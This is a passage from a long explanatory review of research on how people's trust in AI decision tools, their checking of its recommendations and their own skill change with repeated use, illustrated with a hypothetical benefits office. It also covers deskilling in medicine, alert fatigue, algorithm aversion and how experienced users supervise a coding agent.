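People do not necessarily follow the formula. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an influential early experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray from 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for three days and could set its two pumps and heater to manual or automatic control. After each of 60 trials, they rated their trust on a ten-point scale. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply at two points where the experimenters introduced a pump fault.

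Lee and Moray found that they could model trust in any trial from trust in the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a fault had occurred. Trust therefore carries over, so an officer opening case 301 brings most of his attitude towards the tool from case 300. This means two officers with identical screens may respond differently because one of them had a bad experience with the tool last week.

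Yang and colleagues measured these changes in finer detail. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures, then tried to pick the one they had seen before from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose by themselves, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on how the participant had answered, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

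Researchers often sum this up by saying that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. Part of the imbalance follows from the formula. If someone's trust stands at 75 per cent, a failure moves the estimate three times as far as a success, because there is more room below it than above. Yang and colleagues measured drops roughly three times the size of the gains. It is therefore not in itself irrational to lose more trust after an error than one gains after a success.

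The effect of participants' own results on their trust is harder to justify. Trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points when a wrong recommendation led someone to abandon a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when the person kept the correct answer, even though the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases. An officer may similarly lose less trust in the tool over mistakes they catch, because no applicant suffered, although each is as much evidence about the tool as a mistake they miss.

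Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, extended the formula to fit people better. Each success adds one weight to a, each failure adds another to b, and both weights are set for each person. If both are 1, this is the simple formula. They tested the model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials, and for most participants failures weighed more than successes. After learning from each person's first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials, the model's predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of Lee and Moray's model was off by about 0.10.

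When successes and failures carry unequal weight, trust doesn't settle at the tool's true reliability. If failures count two and a half times as much as successes, trust in the illustrative benefits tool ends up near 88 per cent, though the tool is right in 95 per cent of cases. Skitka's students also underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed many of its wrong instructions, so checking seems to depend on something besides how reliable people think a tool is.

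The averages also hide differences between people. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however well the drones performed. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), a follow-up study, again found three types. An office's staff are therefore unlikely to all come to trust a good tool at the same pace.

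### The feedback trap

Guo and Yang illustrate their model with an elderly person whose home robot reminds them of a medical appointment. The doctor has moved the appointment, but the robot's calendar is out of date. The person arrives at the surgery, discovers the mistake and trusts the robot less. In the benefits office, the warehouse worker discovers the mistake, and the officer who confirmed her refusal may never hear of it.

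This missing feedback can make a tool look more reliable than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and that the officer, like Ruth, catches 80 per cent of the errors by opening the file. Each check takes him 3 minutes, and for each error that gets through, the office later spends 100 minutes on telephone calls, an appeal and a corrected payment. Over 1,000 applications, he spends 3,000 minutes on checks and catches, on average, 40 of the tool's 50 errors. This saves the office 4,000 minutes of later work, 1,000 more than he spent checking.

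Then two colleagues fall ill, and he has time to check only one case in five, which he picks at random. In 200 checks he finds 8 errors. He approves the other 800 recommendations without opening the files. About 40 of those are wrong, but nobody tells him, so he counts all 800 as correct.

His own tally now shows 8 errors in 1,000 cases, a rate of 0.8 per cent. At that rate, a 3-minute check would save only 0.8 minutes on average. He concludes that checking is a waste of time and stops, although the tool is as unreliable as it was when checks saved more time than they took.

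He has divided the 8 errors by all 1,000 cases instead of the 200 he checked. The error rate among checked cases is still 4 per cent, so each check was still saving 4 minutes. The same mistake distorts the learning formula. If he starts with a = 8 and b = 2 and enters 992 successes and 8 failures, his trust rises to 99.0 per cent. If he entered only the 200 cases he checked, it would be 95.2 per cent, which is still slightly too high because his checks miss one error in five and he counts the missed errors as successes.

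| Share of cases checked | Errors found in 1,000 cases | Errors that get through | Apparent saving per check | Actual saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 10 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Nine in ten | 36 | 14 | 3.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Seven in ten | 28 | 22 | 2.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| One in five | 8 | 42 | 0.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| None | 0 | 50 | None | 4 minutes, if he checked |

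On these figures, an officer who checks more than three cases in four undervalues his checks but still finds them worth the 3 minutes. If he checks fewer than that, they no longer seem worth the time. This gives him a reason to check even fewer cases, which makes checking seem less worthwhile still. Once he stops checking, he finds no errors at all, and only outside evidence could change his mind.

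Appeals could restore some feedback on wrong decisions, but an appeal may take months and go to another team. Applicants whom the tool wrongly recommended for a grant also have no reason to appeal, so an officer who heard only about successful appeals would learn about some of the wrong refusals and almost none of the wrong grants.

The trap also depends on how seriously the office takes an error. The 100 minutes count only the office's time, not what the warehouse worker loses when she has no income. If the office counted each error as 500 minutes, an officer who checked one case in five would still think checking was worthwhile, because even his mistaken estimate of a 0.8 per cent error rate would imply that each check saves 4 minutes on average. His estimate would be as wrong as before, but it would not lead him to stop checking.

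Officers may check less because of a bad tally, but they may also be responding sensibly to a good tool. If the tool were wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, a check would take 3 minutes and save an average of 1.6, so an office that cared only about staff time would be right to stop checking.

### Agreement as evidence

An officer who never counted an unopened file as a success could still overrate the tool by taking its agreement with his own opinion as a sign that it is right. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) sets out a Bayesian model by the philosopher Olsson that works this way. In this model, a person who hears a claim revises both how likely they think it is and how reliable they think its source is. The source gains credibility if the person already thought the claim probable and loses credibility if they thought it improbable.

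Suppose the optimistic officer, whose trust in the tool is 80 per cent, looks at the wage register first. He sees a salary and is 90 per cent sure that the applicant does not qualify. Then the tool recommends refusal. In Olsson's model, this agreement raises his trust to about 81.6 per cent. Learning for certain that the refusal was correct would have raised it only slightly more, to 81.8 per cent under the simple formula.

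He can reasonably trust the tool more when it agrees with him if his opinion comes from independent evidence. Here, though, he and the tool both relied on the same register. If the register is out of date, they agree because they share its mistake, and he still trusts the tool more. He could have formed an independent opinion from the dismissal letter.

If he had no view of his own and thought the applicant was as likely to qualify as not, the recommendation would not change his trust in the tool. By this standard, he should have learned nothing about the tool's reliability from the 800 files he did not open.

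### What researchers have observed and what remains theory

Several steps of the trap have experimental support. Lee and Moray, and later Yang and colleagues, observed that trust rose after successes and fell after failures. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray reported that operators of a simulated process plant used automation they trusted and monitored it less the more they trusted it. This correlation does not show which came first. Operators may have watched less because they trusted the automation, or trusted it partly because they watched less and saw fewer faults, and the feedback trap would involve both.

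It is an assumption that the officer counts unchecked approvals as correct. Yang and colleagues' participants could not make that mistake, because they learned after every pair whether their answer was right. Guo and Yang also assume in their model that people see each result immediately, and they list delayed results as a question for further research. An officer could plausibly count unchecked approvals as correct if the office's software marks each approved case as closed, but he might instead remember that he never checked. Few officers would calculate the minutes saved per check, either. They would more likely feel that they never find anything by checking, which could have the same effect.

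There is good evidence that repetition can make everyday actions, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast, automatic. The same may not hold for a decision about someone's income, which a conscientious officer might approach differently. Experiments on how people respond to AI advice over many cases can test more directly whether it does.

*Habit, Artificial Intelligence and the Ontological Performance of Trust* (2023), an article in a performing arts journal, draws on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Deleuze holds that habits come first and make up the person, whereas most theories start with a person who then acquires habits. In his account, separate moments combine into an expectation before anybody consciously expects anything, a process he calls passive synthesis. The article concludes that trust in AI is at least as much a matter of feeling as of judgment, and that people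 may absorb it from a voice assistant's tone or a company's brand before they have formed an opinion.

The article makes an argument but has no data of its own, and nobody could use it to predict when an officer will stop opening files. Its most useful suggestion is that asking officers what they think of a tool will miss part of their trust in it, which fits what Spillner and colleagues found. The article is less helpful when it urges readers to move beyond asking whether a technology is good or bad and to consider what new ways of thinking it makes possible, because the warehouse worker still needs somebody to ask whether the tool was right about her.

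*Algorithmic Habituation* defines its title term as people's gradual accommodation to the regularities and predictive patterns of AI systems. It describes a self-reinforcing loop in which the AI system detects patterns in what the user does, the user forms stable expectations of the system, thinking takes less effort, the user questions the output less, and behaviour becomes more uniform. The paper predicts that frequent use and predictable outputs will speed up this process, while variable or conflicting outputs will slow it down. It states that the framework is conceptual and has not yet been validated empirically.

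The idea only partly fits the officer's situation, because the benefits tool does not adapt to him between updates, so the step in which the system learns from the user is missing. The name also covers learning, habit and reduced attention, which probably need different remedies. The paper includes an equation in which habituation at one moment equals habituation at the previous moment plus an amount that depends on use, expectation and regularity. But it does not specify how to calculate that amount, and it offers the equation only as an illustration. Unless the amount can be negative, habituation could never decrease, even after an officer discovered a serious error.

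The paper suggests measuring the process with indicators such as shorter response times and fewer overrides. An officer who had formed a habit of approving would show both, but so would one who had correctly learned that the tool was right in 95 per cent of cases and had become quicker at finding the right page in the file.

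## What studies of repeated use have found

An officer who clicks faster and overrides a tool less often may or may not be making worse decisions. To find out, researchers have to compare people who have used the tool for months with people who have just received it, and both groups with people who have never had it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that such comparisons can measure.

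### Four effects of one tool

Their framework covers people who decide a series of cases, with or without recommendations from a tool that stays the same throughout. Y is the share of correct decisions at a particular point in the series, such as the 640th case, and is labelled with two digits. The first digit is 1 if people had the tool for every earlier case and 0 if they never had it. The second is 1 if they have the tool for the present case and 0 if they don't. For example, Y(1,0) is the share of correct decisions among people who had the tool for every earlier case but don't have it for the present one.

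| Effect | What it compares | Formula | Illustrative figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate (δ) | First use with no use | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 94 − 90 = +4 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Long use with first use | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 88 − 94 = −6 |
| Global (τ) | Long use with no use | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 88 − 90 = −2 |
| Skilling (λ) | Losing the tool after long use with never having had it | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 87 − 90 = −3 |

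In an imaginary office, an AI tool is right in 88 per cent of cases. Officers who have never used it decide 90 per cent of cases correctly. Officers using it for the first time catch half of its 12 errors in every hundred cases and leave its correct recommendations alone, so they reach 94 per cent. After months of use, they confirm every recommendation, and their accuracy falls to the tool's 88 per cent. When the office switches the tool off, they do slightly worse than colleagues who never had it.

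The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect, because Y(0,1) cancels out. Here, +4 and −6 make −2. If the office had tested the tool for one morning, it would have seen only the four-point gain. If it had compared only long use with no use, it would have seen a two-point loss and might have concluded that the tool was useless, even though it helped while the officers checked it.

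Rubber-stamping would do less damage in the office with 1,000 applications. An officer there who confirms everything is still right in 950 cases, so the global effect would be negative only if officers without the tool got more than 950 right.

A tool may also confuse people at first and help them once they have learned to use it. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before anyone uses the tool on actual cases. If a benefit fades instead, they suggest regular refresher training, or showing recommendations only where people are likely to find them helpful.

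Wang and Baiocchi's habituation effect is broader than what psychologists mean by habituation. It includes everything that repeated use of the tool does to the quality of decisions, so learning that the tool is reliable, forming an approval habit and ceasing to notice a warning can all contribute to it. A negative value could mean either that officers came to follow the tool too readily or that they came to ignore it, and they recommend interviewing people to find out which.

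An office can't read this effect off its own records either. Suppose the tool improved decisions by four points in June and made them two points worse in December. Part of the change may come from repeated use, but the applications may also have become harder, or the officers may have become better at deciding without help, which leaves the tool less to add. In symbols, the change in the global effect since the first case is

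τ(t) − τ(1) = [δ(t) − δ(1)] + Δ(t)

and only Δ(t) is due to repeated use. To separate the two parts, the office would need some officers who see the tool for the first time in December.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial to separate a tool's immediate effect from its skilling effect, which is the change in users' own skill. Some participants have the tool throughout and some never have it. Others start using it at staggered points, and a further group begins with it and loses it at staggered points. At any given point, the people who have just started using the tool show the immediate effect, and those who have just lost it show the skilling effect.

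### What most trials leave out

Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included someone who used the advice more than once, but only 51 (18.6 per cent) examined whether its effect changed with exposure or lingered after people lost access to it. Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, did the search, screening and initial data extraction. One of the researchers checked its entries and changed 36 of those on repeated exposure. The count is therefore approximate, but only a large number of further errors would change the finding that most trials did not examine these effects.

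The trials were also short. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions, and a busy benefits officer may make more than that in a morning. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases. Most of this evidence therefore describes people with little experience of the tool, and an office that cites it to justify years of daily use is assuming that habituation has no effect.

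Some trials may also misstate the effect they set out to measure. In 52 of the 274, the researchers randomised individual decisions, so that a participant might have advice on one case and none on the next. After a while, everyone has had advice on about half of the earlier cases, and nobody represents either constant use or no use. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for a simple model in which people agree with the tool more often the more they have used it. In a long trial, the error approaches

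−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of cases with advice, μ is the tool's accuracy, and β is how much constant use raises the probability that a person agrees with it. If half the cases come with advice, the tool is right 95 per cent of the time and β is 0.2, the error is −0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or −0.09. The trial would report an effect nine percentage points too low.

It would be too low because, in this model, agreeing more often with a good tool improves decisions. The model assumes that people are no more likely to disagree when the tool is wrong than when it is right. That may be true of someone who overrides at random, but not of Ruth, who reads every file and disagrees mainly when the tool has made a mistake. If she began to agree more often, her decisions would get worse. The formula is therefore better evidence that the distortion can be large than that it runs in a particular direction.

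In simulations of the same model, the better design estimated the tool's average effect more accurately only with more than about 175 participants when earlier use had a strong influence (β = 0.2), and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak (β = 0.05). The median trial in the review had 89 participants. Few hospitals or benefits offices could run a trial with thousands of reviewers, so the evidence for weak effects may stay limited for some time.

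Even researchers who test whether advice on one decision affects later ones may not have enough data to detect an effect. Wang and Baiocchi describe a field experiment by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, in which a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial and saw algorithmic advice in randomly chosen cases. Imai and colleagues found no sign that earlier advice affected the judge's later decisions, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak.

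### Less attention to a steady machine

Concern about repeated use long predates current AI. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

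After about 20 minutes, people using the steady routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using the changing one. The steady routine caught few malfunctions for some participants, so steadiness seems to matter as well as a good record. The benefits tool is steady in this sense if it gets about one application in 20 wrong every week.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to monitor the systems. They detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine was steady, so the decline depended on having other work to do. An officer who reviews recommendations between telephone calls is closer to the participants who were also steering. An office that gives its reviewers extra duties because the tool has made their work lighter may be creating the conditions for the decline.

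Twenty minutes is a short time to form a habit. A simpler possible explanation is that the participants learned roughly how much the routine caught and turned their attention to the steering, which needed it more. People can't learn how much a routine catches if it changes every ten minutes, so they have to keep checking. On this reading, the participants divided their attention sensibly, given what they knew. But they still missed malfunctions, which in a real aircraft could endanger passengers whatever the reason for missing them.

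### Trust within a single session

Yang and colleagues measured how much trust rose or fell after each recommendation, and its level at the end. Each participant worked with only one aid, which was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. After 40 trials, which took about nine minutes for those tested in person, average trust out of 100 was 56.6 for the 70 per cent aid, 73.8 for the 80 per cent aid and 81.6 for the 90 per cent aid.

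A correct or wrong recommendation changed people's trust by a similar amount whichever aid they had. Differences in trust built up because a less reliable aid was wrong more often. Trust changed quickly, apparently because participants learned from outcomes, but unlike most officers, they always found out whether they had been right.

Participants who had said beforehand that they tended to trust machines still trusted the aid more after 40 trials. The learning formula predicts this, since the effect of a starting attitude fades only as cases accumulate. Trust also varied widely among people who worked with the same aid. For the least reliable aid, average trust was 56.6 with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, so the average describes few of those participants well.

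*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on a task closer to casework. People estimated prison sentences in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI system that was either accurate or inaccurate and gave explanations that were either human-like or not. They trusted the accurate system more. Over the 20 cases, their reported trust in it rose, while trust measured by their behaviour simply did not fall. Human-like explanations made no general difference, but they increased trust in the accurate system.

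The behavioural measure gives much weaker evidence than the questionnaire that people were coming to depend on the system more and more. If the researchers had used only the questionnaire, they would have concluded that dependence was growing.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) summarises the later work of Kahr and colleagues, who moved from laboratory studies to a 2025 field study of logistics professionals using an AI planning system. These experts came to trust the system over time, even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust depended partly on its performance, but also on its transparency and consistency and on their own interpersonal values. In another study, Kahr and colleagues found that the timing of the system's errors also mattered, and that early errors can put people off a tool that is good overall.

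The logistics study is more relevant to a benefits office than any nine-minute experiment because its participants used the system in their own jobs. But de Jong objects that such research measures whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they could still do the work without it. A planner might follow a good system for the right reasons and still slowly forget how to plan.

### Wrong suggestions after correct ones

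In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment with 27 radiologists who read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested diagnostic category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from about 82 to 46 per cent.

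Wrong suggestions misled even radiologists who had been reading mammograms for many years, so an office can't assume that its senior staff will catch what others miss. The experiment does not show that repeated use was responsible, though. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment has no group that saw a wrong one on the first image and, in Wang and Baiocchi's terms, can't compare long use with first use.

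The AI system was fake, so later progress in AI does not make the result obsolete. Progress does change how the result applies, because better systems make fewer errors. A radiologist today might see hundreds of correct suggestions before a wrong one, instead of ten.

*The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared three kinds of help from a chatbot: instructions only, answers only, and both together. In a 2026 article for policymakers, Spatola reports that help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

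That finding would be bad news for Joan, who opens a file only if something on the screen alarms her. If months of relying on the tool make her worse at spotting obvious errors, she ends up in the same position as Karim, who never looks.

The people who relied most on the help may also have been those who found the task hardest, and they would then have missed more errors anyway. Researchers can assign the kind of help people get, but people decide how much to rely on it. Spatola's article gives no figures for judging how much of the effect this could explain. The benefits tool does, however, provide the kind of help he warns about, since it displays "refuse" and leaves the officer to work out why.

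### What remains when the tool is gone

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot these growths. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 examinations they carried out without AI.

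Six percentage points is a large drop, and missed adenomas can lead to deaths. But critics pointed out that the study was observational and compared two periods between which other things had changed. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, and busier doctors may have looked less thoroughly. The patients may also have differed.

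The skilling effect is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), with both outcomes measured at the same point in time. Budzyń and colleagues observed Y(1,0) in the later period but Y(0,0) only in the earlier one. To measure the effect, they would also have needed doctors who worked through the later period, with its heavier workload, and had never used the AI.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. A doctor used to on-screen alerts may search less actively on a day without them, although she could still find the adenomas if she searched as she did before. Reminding her might be enough to correct this habit of waiting for the alert. If she could no longer recognise a flat adenoma, she would need retraining.

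*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a general framework for questions like this. It distinguishes what a person achieves with AI from the state in which the person goes on to the next task. That state can include competence, judgment, biases and willingness to rely on AI, each of which can change separately. The paper defines the residual effect as the difference between this state and the one that a different history would have produced. That other history could also involve AI, for example the same tool with better feedback, which is often the more useful comparison for an office that has already decided to keep its tool.

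They also warn against treating poor performance without a tool as proof of harm. Someone who has always used a calculator does worse without one, but that may only show that calculators are useful. To find harm, researchers have to compare how people with different histories of using the tool perform without it. The skilling effect is based on this kind of comparison, since neither group has the tool when they are compared.

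A single number may not describe how using AI affects people's later work without it. Vicente and colleagues (2025) had 86 medical students work on a simulated diagnostic task, some with AI advice and some without. The AI was right about most cases but always wrong about one kind of difficult case. Then all the students worked without it. On that difficult kind, students who had used the AI made errors in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for the others. On the kinds the AI had got right, they made almost no errors, while the others were wrong in about 2 per cent of cases. The skilling effect, meaning the change in unaided accuracy from having used AI, was therefore about −25 percentage points on the difficult kind and +2 on the others.

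The students also carried the mistake over to new, ambiguous cases. Those who had used the AI chose the answer that matched its bias 76 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for those who had not.

This result is worrying for an office that plans to switch off a faulty tool and go back to manual decisions. The benefits tool treats a salary in the wage register as proof of current income. An officer who has confirmed hundreds of refusals made on that basis may keep applying the rule himself, so he could refuse the warehouse worker for the same reason without the tool.

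Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution that the students may have learned one wrong threshold, which happened to help them slightly on some cases and hurt them badly on others. The original statistical tests also treated each answer as independent, although each student gave many. The gap of 26 to 1 per cent seems too wide for this to explain the main result, but the small gain on the other cases is much less certain.

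How a tool delivers its advice also seems to affect how well people do later without it. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) gave medical students AI advice in a diagnostic task that involved a criterion nobody had told them about. Some students also learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Later, without AI, students who had received this feedback were right in about 55.8 per cent of the cases that depended on the hidden criterion, compared with about 48.0 per cent for those who had received only advice and about 46.2 per cent for those who had received advice and seen the AI's confidence.

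An officer in the feedback trap lacks feedback, but the reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues gives reason to hesitate before concluding that feedback teaches people to judge for themselves. Feedback changed how the students decided later, but it may not have made them better at it. The correct answer to every hidden-criterion case was "positive", so students could do better on those cases simply by saying "positive" more often. The students with feedback did worse on the cases with known criteria, and overall accuracy was about 65 to 66 per cent in all three groups.

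A much-cited classroom experiment is also less alarming on closer inspection. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had some high-school classes practise mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot and others with a version designed as a tutor. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 0.137 but lowered scores by 0.054 on an exam taken without AI a few minutes later. The tutor raised practice scores by 0.361 and left exam scores almost unchanged.

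The data come from only 44 classrooms. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used statistical methods suited to so few, the effect of the ordinary chatbot on the exam could have been anything from a loss of 0.124 to a gain of 0.015. The evidence that the chatbot harmed learning is therefore weak. The gains during practice remained under these methods, but they did not show how the students would do in the exam. Similarly, an office that tracks only how well its officers decide with the tool can't tell how well they would decide without it.

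### Experienced users of an AI agent

A person overseeing an AI agent can approve each step of a task, or let the agent carry on and stop it when something looks wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people use its own programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Judging by approvals alone, experience seems to make people careless.

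But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. They may have moved from supervising in the loop to supervising on the loop. Fewer approvals need not mean less supervision, because someone who approves every action without reading it supervises less than someone who approves nothing in advance but follows the work and stops it at the right moment.

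More interruptions need not mean better supervision either. A user may interrupt because he forgot to mention something, or because he has started giving the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, which is easier to sell if customers believe they can supervise it without approving each step. An independent researcher would want to plant errors in the agent's work and count how many users catch.

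A benefits office could not simply copy the experienced programmers. A programmer can run the finished software and see whether it works, but an officer may never hear about a wrong refusal. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a person should also review every decision, so stepping in now and then would not be enough.

### Learning, habit or habituation

The studies differ in which of these three processes they can reveal.

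| Study | What changed or differed | What it can show about the process |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Attention to a steady machine | Learning and fading attention are both possible |
| Yang and colleagues | Trust after each outcome | Learning |
| Kahr and colleagues | Reported trust over 20 cases | Probably learning |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Accuracy with right and wrong suggestions | Automation bias, but no change over time |
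| Spatola | Reliance, then detection of errors | Learning and habit are both possible |
| Vicente and colleagues | Unaided answers after AI advice | Learning of a wrong rule |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Unaided detection before and after AI | A change with an uncertain cause |
| Anthropic | Approvals and interruptions | Changing supervision, perhaps through learning |

The evidence is strongest for learning, partly because it is the easiest to observe in an hour. Most of the studies measure reliance or trust, and both can rise because people have correctly learned that a tool is good. The evidence for habituation comes more from research on warnings, which people start to dismiss automatically when they see them often. De Jong expects that prompts to reconsider AI advice could lose their effect in the same way.

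Researchers could test for habit by running the thought experiment about the supplier's email as a real experiment, with one group of officers who have confirmed 50 recommendations and another who have confirmed 2,000. If both groups believe the news that the tool has got worse, but only the practised officers keep confirming until the buttons move, habit could explain the difference and their beliefs couldn't. None of the studies in the table ran this test.

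## How distrust forms and why overrides go wrong

People can also learn to dismiss a system's output through repeated use. Prescribing software warns clinicians when a drug may interact with another drug or trigger a patient's allergy. At a network of health centres in and around New York, doctors and nurse practitioners accepted fewer than one in a hundred of these warnings. Overriding a warning doesn't prove that a clinician used independent judgment. Someone who closes every warning unread will miss the ones that matter, just as Karim, who confirms everything without opening a file, will miss the refusals that are wrong.

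### Too many alerts

The New York figures come from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which analysed the records of 112 clinicians over three and a half years. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted about 19 per cent of them. The drug warnings added roughly another 1,000 a year.

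People usually call this alert fatigue, and Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for it. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. Or they may become desensitised, responding less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it, which is close to what psychologists call habituation.

The evidence supported overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. But when Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, they found no decline in acceptance over time. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference either.

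Six reminders are not many, and in an earlier study the paper cites, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Still, the New York clinicians seem to have reacted more to how little information the alerts gave than to how long they had been seeing them.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, includes 48 studies that looked at alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. The review describes nursing staff who ignored alarms or switched them off. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one staff member reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them.

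A person can have good reason to doubt an alert and still be wrong to ignore it. Suppose the tool in the illustrative benefits office also flags possible errors, and only 5 flags in 100 are right. The officer rightly learns to expect the next flag to be false. But if reading a flagged file takes 3 minutes and a missed error creates 100 minutes of later work, reading each flagged file saves an average of 5 minutes of later work, provided he recognises the error when he sees it. Ignoring the flags would save the office time only if fewer than 3 in 100 were right.

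### After a visible error

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to an algorithm that forecasts better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed in five studies that it grows when people see the algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well business students had done. Some began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw the true results alongside a statistical model's forecasts, their own, or both, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten further cases would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

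People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

Participants lost less confidence in themselves after seeing their own results than in the model after seeing it perform, even though their own errors were larger. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model perform. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

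Inflated expectations may explain some of this. In a later study, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. They also expected a human forecaster to get about 17 right, and the forecaster got 2. If disappointment were the only cause, people should have turned against both.

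Kahr and colleagues found that early errors can put people off a tool. The simple formula for trust does not account for this, because after 95 successes and 5 failures it gives the same trust whether the failures came first or last. Perhaps people who give up on a tool early ignore its later successes. A benefits officer who caught a bad mistake on his first morning might override the tool freely from then on, and unless somebody told him which of his overrides were wrong, he would have no reason to reconsider. This is the feedback trap in reverse, because the officer counts his own unchecked decisions as correct instead of the tool's.

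### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Some participants read that it came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. (Both were accurate, since the algorithm simply averaged earlier guesses.) Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

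weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, then 152 after seeing advice of 163, would have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 45 per cent. The average weight was 45 per cent for advice from an algorithm and 30 per cent for advice from people.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. The preference also depends on who the human alternative is. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people, 88 per cent chose the model over another participant, but only 66 per cent chose it over themselves.

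Researchers seem to have overestimated people's aversion to algorithms. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of an experiment on romantic attraction. On average, they expected people to give less weight to the algorithm's advice, but people gave it more.

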